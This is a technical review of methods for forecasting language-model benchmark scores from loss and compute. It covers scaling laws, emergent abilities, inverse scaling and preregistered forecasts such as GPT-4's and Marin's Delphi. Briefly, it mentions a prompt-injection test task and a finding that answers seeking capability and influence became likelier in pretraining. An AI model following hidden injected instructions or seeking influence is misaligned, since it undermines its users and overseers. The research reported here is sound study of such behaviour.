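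They also report the relative error of each step for the 7-billion model:

| Task | Loss forecast | Accuracy from the true loss | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

The two errors add up on ARC-Challenge but cancel on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Someone who saw only BoolQ's final error of 1.8% would be far too confident in the method, so forecasters should publish both steps, including the predicted loss. The eight-task averages above omit BoolQ and Winogrande because Bhagia and colleagues considered them too noisy.

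They suggest using the noise in task loss between checkpoints as a warning sign, since it correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, and without it the correlation across the other nine tasks is only about 0.33. The choice of soft metric also made a large difference. Using ordinary loss on web text instead of task loss reduced the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the error on MMLU for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 5.0%. Forecasters therefore have to choose both the metric and the rule for dropping runs before they see the target's score.

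Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. They fitted formulas to scores on 12 benchmarks from runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then tested the formulas on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct power law had an average error of 1.5 points in their comparison of methods and 2.0 in a separate breakdown by benchmark. Two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. They attribute these larger errors to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

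This is decent evidence that the direct method works for short extrapolations, but the tests extrapolated by much less than the factors of 80 and 200 that Bhagia and colleagues attempted. Their own direct, one-step formula missed by more than 30 points on average, so the success of one direct formula is little reason to trust another.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu. They trained it on the accuracy curves of 144 published training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. NeuNeu forecasts accuracy for the rest of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained currently gives to 256,000 separate tokens. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to each task. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the results.

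Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true future loss, which they describe as a strict advantage. But NeuNeu had an advantage too, because it was given the early scores of the run it was forecasting. A version given only those scores, with no probabilities, had an error of 2.11 points on MMLU, close to the full version's 2.02 and well below the sigmoid's 3.57. On that benchmark, at least, most of the improvement over the sigmoid came from the run's early scores. NeuNeu can therefore help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one.

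| Study | What it forecast | Extrapolation factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 24 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Four single tasks | 24 | 2% to 82% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight tasks, two-step | 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, direct | Up to 6.7 | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
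| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, two-step | Up to 6.7 | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks, rest of the same run | Up to 5 | 2.0 points |

### Why the studies disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected their 17. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others the scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly. (A later section covers claims about sudden jumps and declining scores.)

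The two papers used the same models, so the choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above guessing. This is reasonable for measuring a signal, but it limits their result to tasks that small models can already partly do. Many newer benchmarks are too hard for small models to do even partly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tried the earlier methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming.

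One way around this is to make the tasks easier for small models, which can score near zero without hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes giving models different amounts of help with each question and fitting accuracy to compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero then gives a forecast for the original benchmark. The median error for the largest model in each family was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

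The definition of success matters nearly as much. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted tasks that follow a steep sigmoid as failures because such curves are hard to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues would fit a sigmoid to those tasks and count a close forecast as a success. The 39% is therefore a reason to be cautious about straight-line extrapolation, but it doesn't estimate how often other methods work. Many of the models were also small enough to score near chance on the harder tasks, so some of the missing trends might appear in larger models.

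Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If 17 forecasts had independent errors of similar size, averaging them would divide the typical error by about four. On RedPajama, Gadre and colleagues' single-task errors were between 5% and 26%, so if they were independent, the forecast of the average would typically be off by much more than 0.05%. The errors happened to cancel unusually well. A developer who needs to know how well the model will write code also can't learn that from an accurate forecast of the average.

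Changing the validation text can reverse which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama by plotting their benchmark scores against their loss on a common validation text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when the validation text came from C4, but C4 looked better when the text was computer code. On HellaSwag, the two collections gave the same curve with C4 as the validation text, but C4 was clearly ahead with code. For each benchmark, the models and their scores stayed the same, and only the losses they were plotted against changed.

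Small differences in the test can also change whether scores follow a predictable trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in another project, which offered more answer choices per question. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the second project, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a predictable trend in their own setup, and the evidence supports this. They also acknowledge that better techniques may make the forecasts more reliable, as they did for neural network training.

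### When equal loss means equal capability

Every two-step forecast assumes that the large model will lie on the same loss-to-accuracy curve as the small ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested a closely related assumption with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related a model's loss on general text, L₁, to its loss on the right answers of a benchmark, L₂:

L₂ = K·(L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the new models moved off the curve. Model size, context length (the amount of text the model handles at once) and ordinary optimizer settings had almost no effect, and the tokenizer and architecture had little. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. These are models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens:

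| Training data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, predicted general text best. But they were much worse at predicting the right answers to benchmark questions than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. For the Mamba models, more than half of that gap came from MMLU. A developer who chose between the two collections by loss on general text would have picked the wrong one for these benchmarks.

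With the training data fixed, then, models with equal loss were roughly equally capable, if capability is measured by loss on the right answers. Their accuracy could still differ, because it also depends on how much probability a model assigns to the wrong answers. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing accuracy directly. Its models differed in size and in the method used to stretch a limited supply of text, but their average accuracy on five tasks still fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss.

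Two papers from 2026 describe cases where loss did not reliably predict benchmark scores. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) changed the data in the middle of a training run and fitted a separate loss-to-score curve to each stage. With ordinary validation loss, the two curves were far apart. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a series of second-stage runs in which benchmark scores got worse as final loss fell, possibly because the new training data didn't match the benchmarks. Many developers now change the data towards the end of pretraining, so a curve fitted to the first stage can easily mislead them.

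An unusual optimizer can also change how benchmark scores relate to pretraining loss. *Nexus* (2026) presents one that reaches nearly the same loss as a standard optimizer but gives better benchmark scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimizer settings had little effect on this relationship, but they tried only common settings and warned that a different approach might behave differently. Some abilities also hardly affect the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models of the same size can have similar benchmark averages but differ in how well they retrieve a fact from their input after only 500 tokens of unrelated text.

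Finding no difference in benchmark scores is weaker evidence than finding one. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in loss, but the one with the lower loss averaged 41.7% accuracy across seven tasks and the other averaged 42.0%. Models of this size are close to guessing on several of those tasks, so such a small difference in loss would probably not have shown up in the scores.

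Forecasters can predict benchmark scores from loss more reliably by measuring loss on text closer to the benchmark. Sun and colleagues had language models extract the concepts behind benchmark questions and write new validation texts about them. Loss on these texts tracked scores across models with different data and architectures, with a typical error of about 4 points, and the gap after the change of data almost disappeared. Because the texts derive from the benchmarks, they may work less well for abilities the benchmarks don't cover. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) instead combines many validation losses to predict scores on 14 benchmarks, but an accurate fit needed more than 200 validation sets.

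### What averages hide

Held and colleagues study how the gap between two groups of questions or texts changes with scale. If the loss on each group follows a power law in compute, so does their ratio:

G = γ·C^Δβ

γ sets the starting gap. If Δβ, the difference between the two exponents, is negative, the gap closes as compute grows. If it is positive the gap widens, and if it is zero both groups improve at the same relative rate.

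Researchers trained 85 models on each of three datasets, with compute ranging from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. For one dataset, the loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over that range, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The humanities loss went from 29% higher than the science and mathematics loss to only 3% higher. Averaging the loss over all the questions would have shown a smooth decline and hidden the faster improvement on humanities questions.

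Results for regional varieties of English were less uniform. As compute grew, some became easier for the models relative to American English, some became relatively harder, and some kept the same gap. Models generally improved faster on varieties from regions with more English-speaking internet users, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 across the three datasets. This may be because the training data contains more text from those regions. In tests of risky behaviour, Held and colleagues also found that answers linked to capability and influence became more likely during pretraining, while adversarial answers did not.

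The formula is better for describing a gap than for extrapolating it far. In the MMLU example, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplied the ratio of humanities loss to science loss by 0.80. Under the formula, another hundredfold increase would lower the ratio to 0.83, so humanities questions would have a 17% lower loss than science questions. The formula can't show the two groups leveling off together because it leaves out the irreducible loss of each. The gap may reverse, but a forecaster would need larger runs to distinguish a reversal from two curves approaching their floors.

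## Testing claims that an ability appears suddenly or gets worse with scale

Some abilities seem to be missing from small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Larger models also do worse than small ones on some tasks. A forecast made by extending a smooth curve would miss either pattern, so researchers have tried to find out when the patterns are real and what causes them.

### Emergence and the metric explanation

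*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On an emergent task, scores stay near the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on an arithmetic test until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did no better until they had 68 billion. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolating from smaller models. As explained earlier, the general claim is hard to refute, so researchers test it on particular tasks.

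In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its exact-match rate is p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match rate | Right answers expected in 100 questions | Right answers expected in 10,000 questions |
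|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | 11 | 1,074 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 35 | 3,487 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 90 | 9,044 |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it will probably look as if it can't do the task at all. On 10,000 questions it should get about ten right, and its chance of scoring zero is less than 1 in 10,000.

Forecasters can also use the formula to predict such a score. Halving the loss per answer token changes the exact-match rate to its square root, so successive halvings raise it from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. If the loss falls as a power law with no floor, the logarithm of −ln(exact-match rate) falls in a straight line against the logarithm of size. The direct formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy has the same form.

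Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. The above-chance scores are the most convincing result, because a model that lacked the ability would have stayed at chance. The steady improvement is weaker evidence, because there were only four models and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

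They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it were measured with exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those two metrics.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six emergent tasks, the loss on the right answers improved as small models grew, while their scores stayed flat. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what size the scores would start rising sharply, and many emergent tasks are multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. Even if the metric explains a sudden jump, exact match is no less important to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language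 Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer metric. Forecasters don't need to settle that question if the finer metric lets them predict the score they care about.

The best evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese equivalent C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. On these, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size.

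For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer, and the threshold was still there. They also tried the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for always giving each of the four options 25%. A model that is always certain of a randomly chosen option would average 1.5, so the Brier score can halve without the model learning anything about the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had also reported that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, and it is worth comparing those curves with the score for giving every option equal probability before relying on that result.

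Small models are bad at choosing answers by letter, which could explain the threshold on MMLU. But scores on the reading test RACE, which has a similar format, improved from the start, so Du and colleagues think MMLU's difficulty is the more likely reason. They didn't try continuous metrics on GSM8K, so exact-match marking may still explain the jump there.

Once a loss threshold is known, a forecast of the loss gives the size at which the ability should appear, but finding the threshold is harder. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four benchmarks. A forecaster with only those runs would not have known that the threshold was at 2.2, or that there was one. The value of 2.2 also holds only for their text and tokenizer.

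Some later results support thresholds in small models. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes mostly gained the ability to recall earlier sequences at nearly the same loss, although the smallest model sometimes differed. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric can't remove this limit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measures taken inside the models. These cases show that real jumps can happen, but not how many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks are real. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

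### Measuring very low success rates

If an ability only appears to jump because of marking and small tests, small models should succeed occasionally, at a rate that rises steadily with size. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*) looked for these rare successes using PassUntil, a method that asks a model the same question until it has given r right answers. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question, PassUntil can detect success rates near 1 in 100,000.

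Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models did have tiny success rates, which grew steadily with size and mostly followed the straight line described above. Before training the largest model, the team forecast its score on a code-writing benchmark, and the forecast was off by only 0.05%. However, the series also contained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so at 20 tokens per parameter the extrapolation factor was at most about 2.6.

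The estimate r/K, the number of successes divided by the number of samples, is too high on average when r is small, and Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, r/K averages about 7 in 1,000. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids this bias but requires r to be at least 2.

On some tasks the success rate grew smoothly but faster than the straight line, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. A forecast from the small models would have been too low on those tasks, so an ability's growth can be hard to predict even when finer measurement shows that it doesn't appear suddenly. PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so it can't settle the argument about MMLU.

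### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Another approach is to train small models further on examples of the task. A few hundred examples shouldn't help much if the models lack the capacity for it, but should make the ability appear at a smaller scale if they have just seen too little of the task.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it does appear earlier, and that more examples bring it further forward. They described each curve with a flat line followed by a rising one:

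Score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the jump, A is the slope after it, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E according to

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

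They fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked it on the 7- and 13-billion versions. On all four tasks the forecast of E was within 0.1 of the true value. By leaving out the better 3-billion copies, they then measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the best model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
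| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The margin of 0.1 is generous, because lowering the loss by that much from its value at 10^22 FLOP takes about eight times the compute on the corrected Chinchilla curve. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error in the required compute exceeded the lead it was supposed to give. Most of the main forecasts were closer than that, but one GSM8K forecast failed even though the forecasts on either side of it succeeded.

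Their boldest forecast concerns APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that LLaMA 2 would start to improve on it at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no LLaMA 2 model that large to test. A newer model with different training data wouldn't be a fair test, because they assumed the model would be trained the same way as LLaMA 2.

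Snell and colleagues can't tell from their experiments whether the jump moves because fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or because it brings out an ability that is already there. They also found that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when they measured the probability of the right answer, which agrees with Du and colleagues' results.

### Training the same model many times

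Almost every plot of an emergent ability shows one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs generalizing well to the longer numbers and others failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

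An invented example shows why this matters for a ladder with one run per size. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises fairly evenly, from 14% to 31%, 56% and 82%. But a developer who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%. The jump may come at the second, third or fourth size, and a colleague using other seeds could easily see it at a different size.

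The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so scoring doesn't explain them. They also found a real threshold, with successful runs first appearing abruptly when the models reached three layers, well before most runs succeeded. So the smallest model that can learn a task may be far smaller than the size at which a typical run learns it.

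Their MMLU experiment is closer to ordinary language models. They took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced part of its last layers with random values, and trained it again on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around the level of guessing or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently with only 10%. Much of the split was between models that could produce a valid answer and models that couldn't, so it reflects learning the format more than learning the subjects.

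Forecasters should predict the chance that a training run succeeds separately from the score of a successful run. Estimating that chance takes many runs with different random seeds. At a model size where 10% of runs succeed, a developer needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. Developers can afford that many runs only for small models, so when they forecast a single large run, they should give a probability for each outcome.

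### Scores that get worse with scale

Results from a larger model can also refute a prediction that a downward trend will continue. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants had to submit plots of GPT-3 results with their tasks, and eleven tasks won prizes.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tried the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much training compute as the largest GPT-3. As the models got larger, scores kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. The six included Resisting Correction, which asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, Memo Trap, which asks for an unfamiliar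 ending to a famous phrase, and NeQA, which adds a "not" to questions.

A rise at the end doesn't mean the large model solved the task. On many of the six, the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest, and even the best model was often close to guessing. Prompting with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning could also change the trend on the four remaining tasks.

The proposed explanation is that these tasks contain an easier, distracting task. On NeQA, a small model would guess, a medium-sized one would answer as if the "not" weren't there, and a large one would account for it. This would explain scores below chance, because a model that gets 30% on a two-choice test must be following a wrong rule fairly consistently. A forecaster can test this before training a larger model by giving the same models the questions without the "not". If they improve on those questions while getting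 worse on NeQA, they are probably learning the distracting task, and the decline may reverse.

The contest selected tasks because GPT-3's scores on them went down, and some trends selected that way will be unusual or partly due to chance, so seven reversals out of eleven is not a general failure rate for trends. But the reversals do show that a decline across a whole family of models can end with less than ten times more compute. Improvement can also end, as McKenzie and colleagues found with Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in its input. Scores on that task rose with scale and then fell.

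Extrapolating a flat trend can also give a wrong prediction. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. The largest PaLM model later scored above guessing without the major changes they had proposed, so more scale was enough for this test.

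An average can also fall while some of its parts improve. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, on counting, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs didn't get worse. Mixing questions that improve at different rates, as MMLU does, can also mislead a forecaster. Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, invented a benchmark with two groups of questions, one of which larger systems soon answered almost perfectly. A curve fitted to the average scores of the seven smallest systems failed to predict the slowdown that followed, while a model that predicted the score on each question predicted it correctly. They therefore suggest forecasting question by question, but acknowledge that predicting a reversal still takes careful assumptions, especially when the data don't yet show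 one.

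## Registering a forecast and checking it against a larger run

A forecaster who already knows the result of a large run can nearly always find a formula that would have predicted it, or a reason to drop the small runs that spoil the fit. Preregistration prevents this, because the forecaster publishes the forecast and the scoring method before anyone can know the result. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are probably the best known for any large language model, and they came out well, but the company published them only after the run had ended.

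### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of loss and a forecast of programming ability. To forecast loss, the developers fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured loss on code from the company's codebase that they had excluded from the training data. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using its early results, and the model's final loss was very close to the prediction.

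The programming forecast was for HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems graded by running the model's code. It used results from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power law in compute. Because −ln(pass rate) is infinite when a model never solves a problem, the developers used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published a chart for the third-easiest group. They wrote that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

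Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute, and the charts showed each run's compute only as a fraction of the total for GPT-4. A reader could copy the points off the chart and refit the curve, but couldn't measure loss on the private code, repeat a small run, confirm the date of the forecast or find out whether OpenAI had made other forecasts that failed.

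OpenAI has since published more about its losses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by log-perplexity, another name for loss. OpenAI released losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plot these losses against release date, but testing a scaling curve would also require each model's compute.

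Microsoft's response suggests a way to check forecasts on private text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI let Microsoft measure its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code, and the loss was 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so this number is comparable with OpenAI's. A developer could likewise share its test text with an outside evaluator, who would measure both the small runs and the large one.

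### The procedure

A registered test has five steps:

1. Freeze the fit. The forecaster saves the results of the small runs, the rule for leaving any of them out, the fitting code and the fitted constants.
2. Publish the forecast and the scoring rule somewhere that records the date. The rule should specify the test text or benchmark, the checkpoint that counts, and a simple baseline for comparison.
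3. Log every change to the large run, with the reason, before anyone knows how it will affect the final score.
4. Score the run by the published rule.
5. Explain any miss, and test the explanation on something other than the result that suggested it.

Publishing the whole formula along with the single forecast number helps when plans change. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese article on Marin's largest run, reports that the project's announcements gave both 18 and 18.75 trillion training tokens. That difference probably changes the loss by less than 0.001, but if a run stops at half its planned length, a published formula gives the new forecast without anyone having to make a new choice.

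A company that wants to keep its forecast secret until after the run can publish a cryptographic hash of the file beforehand. The hash is a short code that would be different if even one character of the file changed. After the run, the company releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the code. A hash would have let readers confirm the date of the GPT-4 forecasts.

### Delphi

Marin's Delphi suite is a public example of a registered forecast. According to Marin's model card, a written recipe turns any compute budget into a full configuration, including a rule for how the learning rate changes as runs get longer, so the team had few settings left to choose when it trained the target model. The forecast came from runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The target model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens with 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the compute of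 the largest run behind the forecast. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

The team also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K in two steps, first predicting a soft metric and then converting it to accuracy. The soft metric was the log-probability of each answer choice for MMLU and bits per byte for the other two. Every run in the fit used less than about 10^21 FLOP, and Delphi models below that scale have near-chance accuracy, so the team fitted the second step to models from outside the suite. Those models have different training data, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found can change the relation between general loss and benchmark loss.

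The card reports how close the loss forecast came but gives no predicted or measured scores for the three benchmarks, so the 0.2% is evidence about loss only. Even an accurate loss forecast may not show which abilities a model will have, which is what people most want to know. thezvi quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Eliezer Yudkowsky as replying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

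### What a small error is worth

An error in loss is easier to judge after converting it into compute. Suppose that the loss follows L = E + k·C^(−α), and that a run ends with a loss of L′ instead of the forecast L. To reach the forecast, the developer would have to multiply the compute by

((L′ − E)/(L − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the forecast loss is 2.25, the irreducible loss is 1.80 and the compute exponent is 0.15. If the measured loss is 0.2% above the forecast, at 2.2545, the reducible loss is 0.4545 instead of 0.45, or 1% higher. Since 1.01^(1/0.15) is about 1.07, the run would need about 7% more compute to reach the forecast. If the measured loss is 1% above the forecast, the reducible loss is 5% higher and the run would need about 38% more compute.

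The answer depends heavily on the floor, which small runs measure poorly:

| Irreducible loss | Compute to make up a 0.2% miss | Compute to make up a 1% miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 6% more | 31% more |
| 1.80 | 7% more | 38% more |
| 1.90 | 9% more | 51% more |
| 2.00 | 13% more | 78% more |

An error of 38% is small for someone who has extrapolated over a factor of 300 and wants to know roughly how good the model will be, but it is too large for a developer choosing between two recipes that differ in efficiency by 20%.

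Random variation between runs also makes a very small forecast error weaker evidence that the forecasting method is accurate. Marin trained held-out Delphi models with several seeds, so it can compare the forecast error with the differences between seeds. If two seeds typically differ by 0.2%, a forecast error of 0.1% is partly luck.

### Comparing the forecast with a naive one

The next table shows how far two naive forecasts would have missed in the same example, where the true loss is 2.25 at an extrapolation factor of 300. The first is that the large run will have the same loss as the largest small run. The second extends a straight line, on logarithmic axes, through the largest small run and one with a tenth of its compute.

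| Extrapolation factor | True loss | No improvement | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.70 | 2.86 (6% too high) | 2.67 (1% too low) |
| 30 | 2.44 | 2.86 (17% too high) | 2.32 (5% too low) |
| 300 | 2.25 | 2.86 (27% too high) | 2.01 (11% too low) |

In an extrapolation by a factor of 3, a forecast with a 1% error does no better than the straight line. At a factor of 300, a 1% error is about a tenth of the straight line's error, and Delphi's 0.2% error would be about a fiftieth. If Delphi's losses are similar to these, its forecast passed a severe test. GPT-4's extrapolation was longer still, so these naive forecasts would presumably have done even worse, but OpenAI showed its result in a chart without stating the error.

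Marin's next registered run trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, using about 10^23 FLOP. An older recipe provides a better baseline for this run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252. According to Hall, the final loss was within 1% of that forecast, and according to the summary published with Liang's post, it was lower than forecast, so it was probably between 2.23 and 2.25.

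The Delphi law already predicted the loss of an ordinary model with the same compute, so a naive forecaster could have assumed that the new architecture would do no better. Hall credits the new recipe with a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over Delphi's. With the constants used above, that speedup would lower the loss by about 0.15, so the naive forecast would have been around 2.40, more than 6% too high. This calculation is rough, but the registered forecast clearly did better, and its error, equivalent to 38% of compute, is too small to undermine a claimed 6.7-times speedup.

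Benchmark forecasts need baselines too. For Delphi, a "no improvement" baseline would put accuracy near chance, which almost any forecast should beat. A baseline that is harder to beat would leave out the small runs and be fitted only to released models' scores and training compute. If it predicted the new model's MMLU score as well as the Delphi forecast did, most of that forecast's accuracy would have come from other developers' models, and the ladder would have added little.

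### The 535-billion-parameter run

Before training its largest model, Marin trained a ladder of four smaller mixture-of-experts models. Huxiu reports that they ranged from 1.6 billion parameters (61 million active) to 27.7 billion (about 1.2 billion active) and together took about 1% of the final run's compute. The largest model in the ladder had about a nineteenth of the final model's active parameters. If tokens grew in proportion, the final run took about 370 times as much compute as that model, which is close to the factor of 300 that Open Athena gives.

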